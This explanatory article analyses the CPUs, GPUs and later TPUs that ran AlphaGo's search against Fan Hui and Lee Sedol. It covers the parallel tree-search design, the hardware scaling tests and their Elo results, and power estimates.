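# The 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs behind AlphaGo's 2015 win over Fan Hui

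## What the processors did during a game

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built it. Between 5 and 9 October 2015 the program played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the reigning European champion, and won all five games of a formal match. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reported the match the following January. They described a single-machine version of AlphaGo, which ran on one computer with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and a distributed version, which ran across many computers with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Fan Hui faced the distributed version. (A CPU is a general-purpose processor. A GPU is a chip for computer graphics that also happens to suit the arithmetic of neural networks.)

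During the games, the 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs searched for AlphaGo's next move. Training, which sets the internal weights of the neural networks, was already over, and each stage of it had used 50 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Google AI Algorithm Masters Ancient Game of Go* gives a different account, in which one network of about 170 GPUs was used both to train the system and to play the match. The research paper is the more reliable source, since the people who built the program wrote it and it lists the training hardware for each stage. Perhaps the same pool of machines was used for both purposes at different times. In any case, the count of 176 refers to play, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, give it for "AlphaGo Fan", DeepMind's later name for the version that beat Fan Hui.

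### Why the program searches, and with what

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns. That makes roughly 250^150 possible lines of play, a number with 360 digits. The same calculation for chess, with 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns, gives a number with 124 digits. No cluster of computers can search more than a tiny fraction of the lines in either game, so a program has to ignore most moves and judge positions long before the game is over.

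AlphaGo used two neural networks. The policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability, which the search used to concentrate on plausible moves. It was trained on nearly 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The value network took a position and returned a single number estimating who would win.

Earlier Go programs judged positions mostly by rollouts. A rollout is a fast simulated game from the position to the end, with a crude rule choosing the moves for both sides. The programs averaged the results of many rollouts to judge the position. AlphaGo used both rollouts and the value network, and gave them equal weight. Its rollout rule, which was based on small patterns of stones, chose the human expert's move only 24% of the time, compared with about 55% for the policy network in the match version, but it took just 2 microseconds per move.

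AlphaGo combines these parts using Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps a tree with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches, and grows it through repeated simulations. Each simulation follows a path of moves from the root, evaluates the position where it stops, and adds that evaluation to the record of every move on the path. Moves with good records are simulated more often. When the time for its move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move from the root with the most visits. It keeps the part of the tree below that move for the next turn and continues searching while the opponent thinks.

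### One simulation on the cluster

In the distributed version one machine, the master, held the entire tree. Forty search threads, parallel processes that share the tree, did the walking, and they did it only on the master. At each position a thread took the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. Here *Q* is the average result of the move so far, and *u* is a bonus:

$$u = 5\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}$$

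*P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has visited the move, and *N*<sub>all</sub> is the total for all moves from that position. A likely move that hasn't been tried yet gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as the move's visits accumulate, and after enough visits the choice depends mainly on *Q*.

When the thread reached the edge of the tree, the master sent the position there to two kinds of worker to evaluate. A worker CPU played a rollout from it. A worker GPU converted the board into the 19 × 19 grids of features that the networks take as input, then ran the value network, unless an earlier simulation had already obtained a value for the same position. The two results came back at different times, and the master recorded each one as it arrived, in its own pass back up the path. Each move therefore had two tallies, one of rollout results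 and one of value estimates. A move's *Q* is the midpoint of the two averages.

DeepMind could have divided the work differently. *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes root parallelization, in which each worker grows its own tree. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) covers another method, which uses a hash function to distribute the nodes of one tree among the machines. With a single tree on a single master, every rollout improves the same set of records, wherever it ran, but all the traffic goes through one machine.

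### Why the search did not wait for the networks

Silver and colleagues report that the policy network took 3 milliseconds to evaluate a position, 1,500 times as long as one rollout move. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because a rollout consists of hundreds of moves and takes about a millisecond to complete from an empty board. But the 3-millisecond figure seems to be for a smaller network than the one used in the match. The paper's table lists 2.8 milliseconds for a network with 128 filters (pattern detectors) per layer and 4.8 milliseconds for one with 192, as in the match version. In 4.8 milliseconds, 1,202 CPUs could finish about 5,800 rollouts. Waiting for each network result would leave most of the hardware idle, so the search was asynchronous, which meant that threads kept working and the results were added to the tree later.

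DeepMind had run into this problem a year earlier. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, joined a move-predicting network to a tree search on one machine with one GPU. Their program collected 128 new positions, sent them to the GPU as a batch, and continued with rollouts during the 0.15 seconds that the batch took. They reported that this search performed significantly worse than a serial search, which waits for each answer, because it ran on old information for those 0.15 seconds.

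AlphaGo shortened the delay by sending positions to the networks one at a time, in a "mini-batch" of one. GPUs generally process more positions per second when they handle many together. The 2014 batches work out to about 850 positions a second on one GPU, compared with 208 at 4.8 milliseconds per position. This comparison is loose because the networks differed and the GPUs may have too, but it gives an idea of how much throughput AlphaGo's designers may have given up to get each answer sooner. Batches remained the usual practice elsewhere, according to *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021).

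The networks' slowness also limited how fast the tree could grow. A new position entered the tree only after the move leading to it had more than 40 visits. It then received placeholder probabilities from a quick pattern-based rule and joined a queue for the policy network, whose output replaced them. If every simulation had added a position, the queue would have grown for as long as the search ran. Silver and colleagues list a threshold of 40 for the Fan Hui match, but the program adjusted it during play so that positions joined the queue at the rate the GPUs could clear it.

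### Keeping forty threads apart

Threads that read the same records and apply the same formula all reach the same leaf. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* illustrates this with an example in which parallel search fails because three processors do the work of one. The standard remedy is virtual loss. While a simulation is in progress, AlphaGo records three imaginary rollout losses against every move on its path, which makes other threads less likely to choose those moves. When the real rollout result arrives, the master removes the three losses and adds the result.

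A hypothetical move with 6 rollout wins and 4 losses averages 0.2, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. One simulation in progress adds three losses, which lowers the average to −0.08, and a second lowers it to −0.25. For a move with 600 wins and 400 losses, which also averages 0.2, a simulation in progress lowers the average only to 0.196. Threads therefore spread out when moves have few visits, and gather on a move that has kept a good average over many visits. *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* classes this as a "soft penalty"; an older "hard" version changes the average by a fixed amount regardless of the number of visits.

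Other Go programmers were surprised that all this worked so well. In the mailing-list thread that began with Huang's (2016) announcement, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Petr Baudis, a co-author of the Go program Pachi, said he had expected combining slow networks with fast search to be a much bigger problem. He guessed that virtual loss made a lot of difference and wondered whether one lost rollout was enough; AlphaGo used three. He also remarked that anyone who had tried to run this kind of search on a cluster knew how hard it was to benefit from the extra hardware. Experiments from 2010, cited in *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design*, support this remark, since virtual loss on real distributed machines brought no significant speedup beyond 32 cores.

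### How much searching the hardware allowed

The published timings give a rough upper limit on the cluster's speed. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 rollouts a second per CPU thread on an empty board, so 1,202 CPUs each running one such thread and nothing else would reach 1.2 million rollouts a second. A GPU that takes 4.8 milliseconds per position can evaluate 208 positions a second, and 176 such GPUs can evaluate about 37,000.

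| | Single-machine version | Distributed version |
|---|---|---|
| Search threads | 40 | 40 |
| CPUs | 48 | 1,202 |
| GPUs | 8 | 176 |
| Rollouts per second (calculated ceiling) | 48,000 | 1.2 million |
| Network evaluations per second (calculated ceiling) | 1,700 | 37,000 |

The numbers in the last two rows are upper limits, calculated from the speed of individual parts rather than measured. They leave out the time taken to send positions between machines, and they assume that the value network took as long to run as the policy network, which has a similar architecture. The rollout figure applies to the opening, since rollouts get shorter as the board fills up.

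The master probably limited speed more than the workers did. For it to start 1.2 million simulations a second, each of its 40 threads would have had to complete a walk down the tree every 33 microseconds, as well as handle all the updates.

The same arithmetic makes sense of the threshold of 40. Each new position needs at least 41 simulations that end at the move leading to it, so even 1.2 million a second could push no more than about 29,000 positions a second into the policy network's queue. The true number would be well below that, because many moves never get to 41 visits. With no threshold, the queue could have received over a million positions a second, and the GPUs could have cleared 37,000 at the very best, with the value network competing for the same chips. (On the single machine, the policy network had two of the eight GPUs and the value network had six. Silver and colleagues do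 not give the split for the cluster.)

Two published remarks suggest that the real rates were closer to the lower ceiling. In a report on a talk Silver gave at a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, Okun writes that the later version that played Lee Sedol studied 100,000 moves a second, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue looked at 100 million. That version ran on different chips, and it is unclear what counts as studying a move. Silver and colleagues state that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov. If they mean positions per second, this suggests a rate in the tens of thousands for AlphaGo, which would fit the number of network evaluations but be far too low for the number of rollouts.

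### What counts as a CPU

The figure of 1,202 CPUs is ambiguous because Silver and colleagues never define "CPU". The word usually means a whole processor chip, which contains several cores that can each run a program on their own. Many cores can also run two streams of instructions at once, known as hardware threads. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) took the term literally and gave the single-machine version "48 central processing units". A computer with 48 separate processor chips would be very unusual, whereas one with 48 cores or hardware threads would be an ordinary large server.

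The list of rival programs in DeepMind's internal tournament also suggests that "CPU" meant a core or hardware thread rather than a chip. It lists Pachi as running on 16 CPUs, and Maddison and colleagues, whose team overlapped with AlphaGo's, had earlier run the same version of Pachi "over 16 threads". Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, writes "48 CPU cores" for the single machine, though the same passage uses "1202 CPUs" for the cluster. Plaat was working from DeepMind's papers, so this is an expert's reading of the phrase rather than new evidence. It is very likely right, although the CPUs may have been hardware threads rather than cores. This would affect any estimate of the number of chips, because 1,202 threads, at two to a core, would be only about 600 cores.

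The paper doesn't name the GPU model either. Maddison and colleagues had used a GeForce GTX Titan Black, a high-end consumer card, in 2014, but that was one desktop-sized experiment. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) mention extensive use of Google's cloud service but no particular card. The only other clue is a chart they published in 2017, which lists a total thermal design power of a little over 40,000 watts for the 176 GPUs. Thermal design power is a rating of the heat a chip gives off under heavy load. The total works out to about 230 watts per GPU, which would fit many powerful cards of the time. Without the model, the number of arithmetic operations the 176 GPUs could perform per second can only be estimated as a range.

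The ratios between the two versions are on firmer ground, as long as DeepMind counted in the same way for both. The distributed version had 25 times the CPUs of the single machine and 22 times the GPUs. To find out what the extra hardware was worth, Silver and colleagues played the versions against each other and rated them on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players predicts how often each will win. A gap of 230 points means that the stronger player wins about 79% of the time, and corresponds roughly to one amateur dan rank. The usual formula for the stronger player's chance, with a gap of *d* points, is

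$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The paper's formula for the chance of winning has an exponential where it needs a power of ten. As printed, it gives 64% instead of the 79% stated in the text. Silver and colleagues set the rating scale by giving Fan Hui 2,908 points, his rating on a public site at the time. On that scale, the single-machine version rated 2,890 and the distributed version 3,140.

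## What more hardware added to playing strength

The 250-point gap between the two versions comes from a larger set of trials. Silver and colleagues tested 14 configurations of AlphaGo with different numbers of search threads, CPUs and GPUs. The configurations played only each other, with at most 2 seconds of thinking per move, and the program BayesElo calculated ratings from the results.

### On one machine

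Ten of the configurations ran on a single computer with 48 CPUs. Four of them kept 40 search threads and changed only the number of GPUs:

| GPUs | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 | |
| 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 2,890 | 40 |

Going from one GPU to two raised AlphaGo's rating five times as much as going from two to four, but that first gain is a poor guide to the usual effect of doubling. At 4.8 milliseconds per position, one GPU can evaluate only about 400 positions in 2 seconds, and the policy and value networks had to share it. The one-GPU version rated 235 points below a version with eight GPUs and no value network, which suggests that it had too few network results. The gain from the last doubling, from four GPUs to eight, is hard to see in the games. The eight-GPU version won 57% of its games against the four-GPU version, with a 95%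 confidence interval of 44% to 70%.

A separate test kept all 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and changed the number of threads:

| Search threads | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2,203 | 2,393 | 2,564 | 2,665 | 2,778 | 2,867 | 2,890 |

The chips were the same throughout, so the 687 points came from using them better. A single thread runs one simulation at a time and probably left most of the CPUs idle. The gains shrank more gradually here, from 190 points for the first doubling of threads to 89 for the step from 16 to 32. Going from 32 threads to 40 added 23 points, and the 40-thread version won only 52% of games against the 32-thread one (42% to 63%).

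### Across many machines

The other four configurations were distributed. The single machine with 40 threads and 8 GPUs played against them as well:

| Version | Threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Win rate against the single machine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 52% (43–61) |
| Distributed | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 68% (59–76) |
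| Distributed, as used against Fan Hui | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 77% (70–82) |
| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 81% (65–91) |

The cluster that played Fan Hui was clearly stronger than the single machine. The smallest cluster had eight times as many GPUs and nine times as many CPUs as the single machine, but it was not clearly stronger, at least in head-to-head games.

The largest cluster had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, about 60% more of each than the Fan Hui version. Some press reports later attributed this hardware to the Lee Sedol match. The cluster was rated 28 points higher than the Fan Hui version and won 53% of the games between them. The interval around that win rate, 39% to 67%, implies that they played only about 45 games. A 28-point gap predicts a 54% win rate, which would take roughly 600 games to distinguish from an even contest. The largest cluster may therefore have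 been slightly better, no better or slightly worse.

Although the 112-GPU version was rated 61 points lower than the 176-GPU version, it won 64% of their games against each other (interval 43% to 80%). The interval fits a sample of about 22 games, so this may well be luck. BayesElo fits all the results together, and the 176-GPU version had the better record against the single machine, over many more games. Still, the result means the exact shape of the curve above 112 GPUs shouldn't be taken too seriously.

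### What the tests cannot separate

Threads, CPUs and GPUs all increase together in the distributed series, so the tests cannot show which of them produced the gains. The only clean comparison is between the single machine and the Fan Hui version, which both used 40 threads. The Fan Hui version was 250 points stronger, which is the gain from the extra processors minus whatever the program lost by sending positions between machines. The number of GPUs doubled 4.5 times, so the gain was about 56 points per doubling.

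Interpolating between the ratings in the thread test gives about 2,730 for a single machine with 12 threads and 2,830 for one with 24. The distributed versions with those thread counts rated about 205 and 250 points higher, and at 40 threads the gap was again 250. This suggests that a cluster added 200 to 250 points at the same number of threads, and that much of the rise from 64 GPUs to 176 came from having more threads. This is only a rough guess, because a thread on the master of a cluster does different work from a thread on a single machine.

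It is also unclear how much time the programs had per move in the most important comparison. The table of scaling results gives a limit of 2 seconds, but the results of the paper's main tournament, which had a 5-second limit, include the same ratings of 2,890 and 3,140. The 77% win rate and its confidence interval are also the same under both limits. Most likely DeepMind played one set of games and reported it twice, or pooled games from both tournaments.

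### Why the gains may have shrunk

Silver and colleagues report the ratings but don't explain why added hardware changed them as it did. Later work on tree search suggests some causes, though nobody has tested them on AlphaGo's cluster.

The simplest explanation is that search has diminishing returns. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program with a similar search and measured its strength at different search budgets. In a test of 200 to 1,600 searches per move, strength rose by about 81 Elo points per doubling over the middle and upper part of the range. Over a wider range, the gains fell off. Going from 100 searches to 1,000 added 469 points, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the one after that added 137. The two largest budgets also used some parallel search, which may have slightly reduced strength, but most of the decline in gains came before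 that could matter much. Chess has many draws and AlphaGo's networks were different, so the numbers don't carry over to Go, though the pattern of diminishing returns probably does.

Another problem with parallel search is that threads have to choose moves before other threads' results are in. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Watch the Unobserved*, call tree search intrinsically sequential because each simulation relies on the results of earlier ones. Virtual loss keeps AlphaGo's threads from crowding onto the same path, but it can also drive them away from the best move. Liu and colleagues propose counting unfinished visits without treating them as losses. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) uses this method for language-model reasoning but still describes parallelizing the search as a significant challenge.

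Stale records probably did not weaken AlphaGo much, however. The share of simulations unfinished at any moment is roughly the time one simulation takes divided by the time spent on the move. A rollout took about 1 millisecond and a network evaluation about 5, out of 2,000 milliseconds per move, so the share was well below 1% unless messages and queues added long delays. Braun found that running 16 searches at once out of a budget of 1,000, or 1.6%, lost about 45 points, which was within the margin of error. With a budget of 100, running 16 at once lost about 235. Virtual loss also hardly affected moves with many visits, so it would rarely have kept threads away from a well-tested move.

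The master machine, which held the only search tree, seems a more likely bottleneck. Once it was sending out positions as fast as it could, more workers would not have helped, though more threads might have let it send them faster. That would fit the estimate above, in which strength rose with the number of threads while the cluster's advantage stayed about the same.

### The match against Fan Hui

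AlphaGo and Fan Hui played one formal and one informal game on each of the match's five days. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2. In the formal games, each player had an hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player used up a period only by taking more than 30 seconds over a move. The informal games had only the overtime periods. Fan Hui chose these conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

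AlphaGo averaged far more time per move against Fan Hui than in the scaling tests. The referee, Toby Manning, reports in Diamond's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016) that the program used about 45 minutes in the first formal game. That game lasted 272 moves, so AlphaGo used about 20 seconds for each of its own moves, ten times the tests' 2-second limit, and it also searched during Fan Hui's turns. The 45 minutes is approximate, because Manning warns that he did not record every detail at the time, and the winning margin he gives for that game differs from DeepMind's by a point.

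On the Go programmers' mailing list, Hideki Kato guessed that AlphaGo thought for almost 30 seconds a move under either time control. If that is about right, AlphaGo lost little thinking time in the informal games, while Fan Hui lost his whole hour. He still won two of them, after playing a formal game each morning. Chance could explain this, since two losses placed at random among the ten games would both fall in the informal five about 22% of the time. According to Diamond's insert, Fan Hui thought he would have done better with longer limits.

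The ratings allow a rough estimate of what the cluster contributed. With Fan Hui at 2,908, the base-10 Elo formula gives each version's chance of winning a game, and from that its chances over five games, assuming that the games are independent:

| Version | Elo rating | Wins one game | Wins all five | Wins at least three of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 47% | 2% | 45% |
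| Distributed, 112 GPUs | 3,079 | 73% | 20% | 87% |
| Distributed, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 79% | 31% | 94% |
| Distributed, 280 GPUs | 3,168 | 82% | 36% | 95% |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that the cluster turned a nearly even match into one that AlphaGo was very likely to win, and made a 5–0 result about 13 times as likely. Using 280 GPUs instead of 176 would have changed these odds little.

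These percentages are much less certain than they look, because Fan Hui's place among the programs depends on the match itself. Silver and colleagues added all ten of his games against AlphaGo to their tournament results, ignoring the difference in time controls, and he played no other program there. AlphaGo won eight of the ten, and an 80% score corresponds to a gap of 241 points, close to the 232 between Fan Hui and the distributed version. The 79% in the table therefore mostly restates the match result, so it isn't evidence that the ratings predicted the match.

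Ten games are also too few for a precise estimate. Eight wins out of ten is compatible with a true winning chance from 48% to 95%. Subtracting the cluster's 250-point rating advantage from each end of that range gives the single machine an 18% to 83% chance per game, and a 4% to 96% chance of winning the match. The central estimate of 45% is reasonable, but the single machine could have been a clear underdog or a clear favourite.

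Even this range assumes that a 250-point gap between two versions of AlphaGo would carry over to games against a person. The two versions used the same networks and presumably had many of the same blind spots, and a deeper search may exploit a copy of the program more reliably than it exploits a human. At 20 seconds a move in the match, rather than the 2 seconds in the tests, both the single machine and the cluster would have searched about ten times as much. If more search brings diminishing returns, the gap between them was probably smaller in the match.

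The games give some reason to think that a weaker AlphaGo could have won. In Manning's account, AlphaGo gave away a large corner in the third formal game and was in a bad position until Fan Hui made a catastrophic overplay, and Fan Hui made another catastrophic mistake in the fifth. The single-machine version might have exploited the same errors, although Fan Hui might never have reached those positions against it.

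## The move to TPUs for the Lee Sedol match

In March 2016, five months after the Fan Hui match, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. This version, AlphaGo Lee, ran its neural networks on 48 Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips Google had designed to run neural networks, instead of on GPUs. Google did not reveal this until two months after the match, so the press reports of March 2016 describe the wrong hardware.

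### The conflicting reports

After the first game, on 9 March, Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* listed 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Those figures came from DeepMind's January paper and were correct for the cluster that played Fan Hui in October 2015, but they weren't evidence of what hardware AlphaGo used against Lee.

Three days later, The Economist's *Showdown* (2016) gave AlphaGo's hardware as 1,920 processor chips and 280 graphics chips, without naming a source. The largest cluster in DeepMind's 2015 scaling tests had the same numbers of chips. Perhaps the writer assumed that DeepMind would use its largest published configuration against Lee Sedol.

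Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had already contradicted this. On 11 March he wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo was using roughly the same amount of computing power as it had against Fan Hui, because "distributing search over further machines has diminishing returns". He was in a position to know, and the scaling tests support his reason. But "computing power" could mean the number of machines, the number of CPUs or the total amount of arithmetic, and the TPU was still secret when he wrote.

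Google disclosed the chip on 18 May. Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, wrote that TPUs had powered AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, letting it search faster and look further ahead, and included a photograph of the server racks. The announcement soon led to a new mix-up when Sverdlik (2016), in *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers*, went straight from the October 2015 win to the hardware Google had built for AlphaGo, as if TPUs had beaten Fan Hui. TPUs could have been used in that match, since by Jouppi's account Google had by then been running them in its data centers for more than a year, but DeepMind's papers consistently list GPUs.

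The number of TPUs appeared in October 2017, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The paper lists 176 GPUs for AlphaGo Fan and 48 TPUs for AlphaGo Lee, each spread over many machines. This is the most reliable account because the team had built both versions and the chip was no longer secret. They had also run a 100-game test, under the match conditions, with the exact program that beat Lee Sedol.

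The figure of 48 TPUs for AlphaGo Lee comes without a CPU count. That version still used rollouts, which ran on CPUs in 2015, so the TPUs were only part of its hardware. Hassabis may have been right about the rest of the hardware.

### What the first TPU could do

Google began the TPU project in 2013, after a projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognized their speech would double the computing load on its data centers. Jouppi, Young and colleagues report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that the company designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

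Most of the work in running a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. The TPU does this in a grid of 256 × 256 units, or 65,536 in all. In each clock cycle, every unit can multiply two 8-bit integers and add the product to a running total. Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google’s first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, show how this leads to the chip's advertised speed:

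$$65{,}536 \times 700\text{ million cycles per second} \approx 46\text{ trillion multiply-adds per second}$$

The TPU can perform 92 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. Its arithmetic units pass intermediate results directly to their neighbours, which saves the energy of storing and rereading them. The chip's thermal design power is 75 watts, and Jouppi and colleagues measured about 40 watts under full load.

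The first TPU could only run networks that were already trained. Training at the time nearly always used floating-point numbers, which can represent very small adjustments to the weights. A finished network usually works well enough with coarser numbers. Quantization replaces each value with one of 256 levels between a preset minimum and maximum. Jouppi and colleagues report that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, so many more multipliers fit on a chip.

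Tree search probably tolerates this rounding well. The policy network's probability for a move matters less as the search visits that move more often, and the search averages the value network's estimates over many positions, so small errors partly cancel. Rounding would do more harm if it consistently pushed the estimates for one kind of position in the same direction.

The TPU also suited AlphaGo because it returned results quickly. AlphaGo's search needed fast results, as Google's online services did, and the 2015 version had sacrificed some GPU throughput to get them. A TPU loses less throughput when results must be fast. In one Google application, which used a different kind of network from AlphaGo's and had a response limit of 7 milliseconds, a GPU reached 37% of its maximum throughput and a TPU reached 80%. The TPU's response times are easier to predict because it has no caches and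 runs a single thread.

### The benchmark against the K80

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two GPU dies on Nvidia's K80 graphics card. They used six neural networks that represented 95% of the TPU workload in Google's data centers. Two of the six, AlphaGo and the image-recognition network Inception, were convolutional networks. The results table lists them as CNN0 and CNN1 but doesn't show which is which.

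| | CNN0 | CNN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 16 | 72 |
| Pooling layers | 0 | 13 |
| Weights | 8 million | 100 million |
| Positions or images per batch | 8 | 32 |
| TPU operations per second (maximum 92 trillion) | 86 trillion | 14 trillion |
| TPU speed relative to one K80 die | 25.4 times | 26.3 times |

CNN0 is almost certainly AlphaGo. It has no pooling layers, which shrink an image inside a network. The table also gives 2,888 operations for every byte of weights that the TPU reads while running CNN0. A convolutional network for Go applies each weight at all 361 points of the board, so a batch of eight positions gives 8 × 361 = 2,888. The number of layers fits less well, since CNN0 has 16 convolutional layers and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give AlphaGo Lee's networks 12. The benchmark table dates from after the match, so CNN0 could be a later network. This hardly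 matters for comparing the chips, since the TPU was 25 to 26 times as fast on both.

CNN0 also came closer to the chip's maximum speed than any of the other networks. The TPU runs at half speed if either the weights or the values passing between layers are 16-bit, so CNN0 must have used 8-bit numbers for nearly everything.

The Next Platform's *Google Rounds Out Insight into TPU Architecture and Inference* called the K80 a strange choice for comparison with the TPU, since it was better suited to training networks than to running them. Google's engineers had also not enabled the K80's Boost mode, which raises its clock speed.

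Jouppi and colleagues had defended the comparison in their paper by pointing to what Google could buy when it deployed the TPU in 2015. They required error protection for the memory inside the chip, which ruled out Nvidia's Maxwell GPUs. Nvidia's P40 could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but it was not available in early 2015. Boost mode made the K80 1.4 times as fast on the one network they tested it on, a recurrent one. The same gain on CNN0 would cut the TPU's lead from 25 times to 18.

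The objection is reasonable for anyone choosing a chip in 2017. For AlphaGo, the relevant comparison is with the GPUs DeepMind used in October 2015. Those could plausibly have been K80s, which Jouppi and colleagues say neural network researchers often used that year.

### Converting TPUs into GPUs

If the 176 GPUs performed like K80 dies and the benchmark ratio applied to AlphaGo Lee's networks, the 48 TPUs were equivalent to about 1,220 GPU dies (48 × 25.4), roughly seven times as many as the Fan Hui cluster had.

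The number of positions evaluated would have risen less, because each took more work. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report 256 filters per layer for AlphaGo Lee, while the networks that played Fan Hui had 192. Every filter reads the output of every filter in the layer before, so the work in a layer grows with the square of its width:

$$\left(\frac{256}{192}\right)^2 \approx 1.8$$

Dividing seven by 1.8 leaves about four times as many evaluations per second.

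The power figures can be checked more directly. Google's standard benchmark servers held either eight K80 dies or four TPUs, along with two Haswell CPUs:

| | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running the networks | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs |
| Chips per server | 8 | 4 |
| Servers needed | 22 | 12 |
| Rated power per server | 1,838 W | 861 W |
| Total rated power | 40.4 kW | 10.3 kW |

Both totals match the 2017 chart by Silver and Hassabis, which shows about 10 kW for AlphaGo Lee. The chart seems to count whole servers, since the 176 K80 dies alone would come to only 26 kW and the 48 TPUs to only 3.6 kW.

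The chart may also help identify the GPUs DeepMind used against Fan Hui. Its figure of 230 watts per GPU is exactly a K80 die's share of a server's rated power, so the 176 GPUs may have been 88 two-die K80 cards. But the chart's makers may simply have applied Google's standard server ratings in 2017, whatever cards had been in the cluster.

The totals may leave out some CPU machines. The 22 GPU servers would have had 792 CPU cores, which is enough if DeepMind's 1,202 "CPUs" were hardware threads, but not if they were cores. Running 1,202 cores in separate Haswell servers would have added about 17 kW. The 12 TPU servers would have had only 432 cores, and those were busy serving the TPUs. When Jouppi and colleagues ran CNN0 on TPUs at full load, the host CPUs drew 69% of their full power. AlphaGo Lee probably had other CPU machines for its rollouts, unless it ran far fewer rollouts than AlphaGo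 Fan.

Some outside estimates of AlphaGo's power use are much higher. Malik (2018), in *ai needs power lots of it*, cites a figure of 300 kW from Kaushik Roy of Purdue University. The blogger Mattheij estimated about 1 megawatt for the Lee Sedol match, based on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs at 200 watts each. Those numbers multiply out to 440 kW, and that cluster did not play the match. Mattheij also treated each "CPU" as a whole processor chip, when it was very likely a core or a thread. At 200 watts each, the 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs of the Fan Hui cluster would use 276 kW, so Roy's figure may come from the same misreading.

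### How sure is the factor of four?

The factor of four assumes that AlphaGo's GPUs worked as efficiently in 2015 as the K80 did in Google's benchmark. They probably didn't, since they handled one position at a time. Another estimate uses the TPU's measured speed of 86 trillion operations a second. CNN0 has 8 million weights and uses each at 361 points, so one position takes about 2.9 billion multiply-adds, or 5.8 billion operations. A TPU would therefore evaluate about 15,000 positions a second, or about 10,000 once communication with the host server adds 51% to the time. At that rate, 48 TPUs would evaluate about 470,000 positions a second, 13 times the ceiling of 37,000 calculated for the Fan Hui cluster.

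This is the most the chips could have done if the search had kept them supplied with positions. If the 100,000 moves a second that Okun reports for AlphaGo Lee were network evaluations, the increase over the old maximum was only about 2.7 times, and the TPUs were idle for much of the match because they had too few positions to evaluate. A fourfold increase is within the range, but the true factor could have been anywhere from three to thirteen.

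### What the chips added to AlphaGo's strength

For their 2017 paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a tournament with 5 seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. With a 595-point lead, AlphaGo Lee should win about 97% of games between them.

Silver's 2017 talk in Wuzhen provides a rough check on the size of the improvement. In Okun's account, AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan a three-stone handicap, meaning the weaker version starts with three stones on the board. One stone corresponds to about one amateur rank, or 230 points, so the difference is about 690 points. Silver warned that handicaps between versions of AlphaGo might not translate directly into human ones, but the two measures are close.

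The chips were one of several changes. DeepMind also made the policy and value networks larger, trained them for longer, and trained the value network on better games. AlphaGo Fan's value network had learned to predict the winner from games that the policy network played against itself without search, while AlphaGo Lee's learned from fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself. Stronger players lose from winning positions less often, so the result of a game more reliably indicates who was ahead in the middle of it. DeepMind repeated the process several times, using each improved program to generate the next set of games.

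The 2015 scaling tests suggest that faster hardware accounted for about 13% to 32% of the total gain. In those tests, strength rose by about 95 points per doubling between 112 and 176 GPUs, and by about 40 per doubling between 176 and 280. Four times the evaluations is two doublings, which would add about 80 to 190 points.

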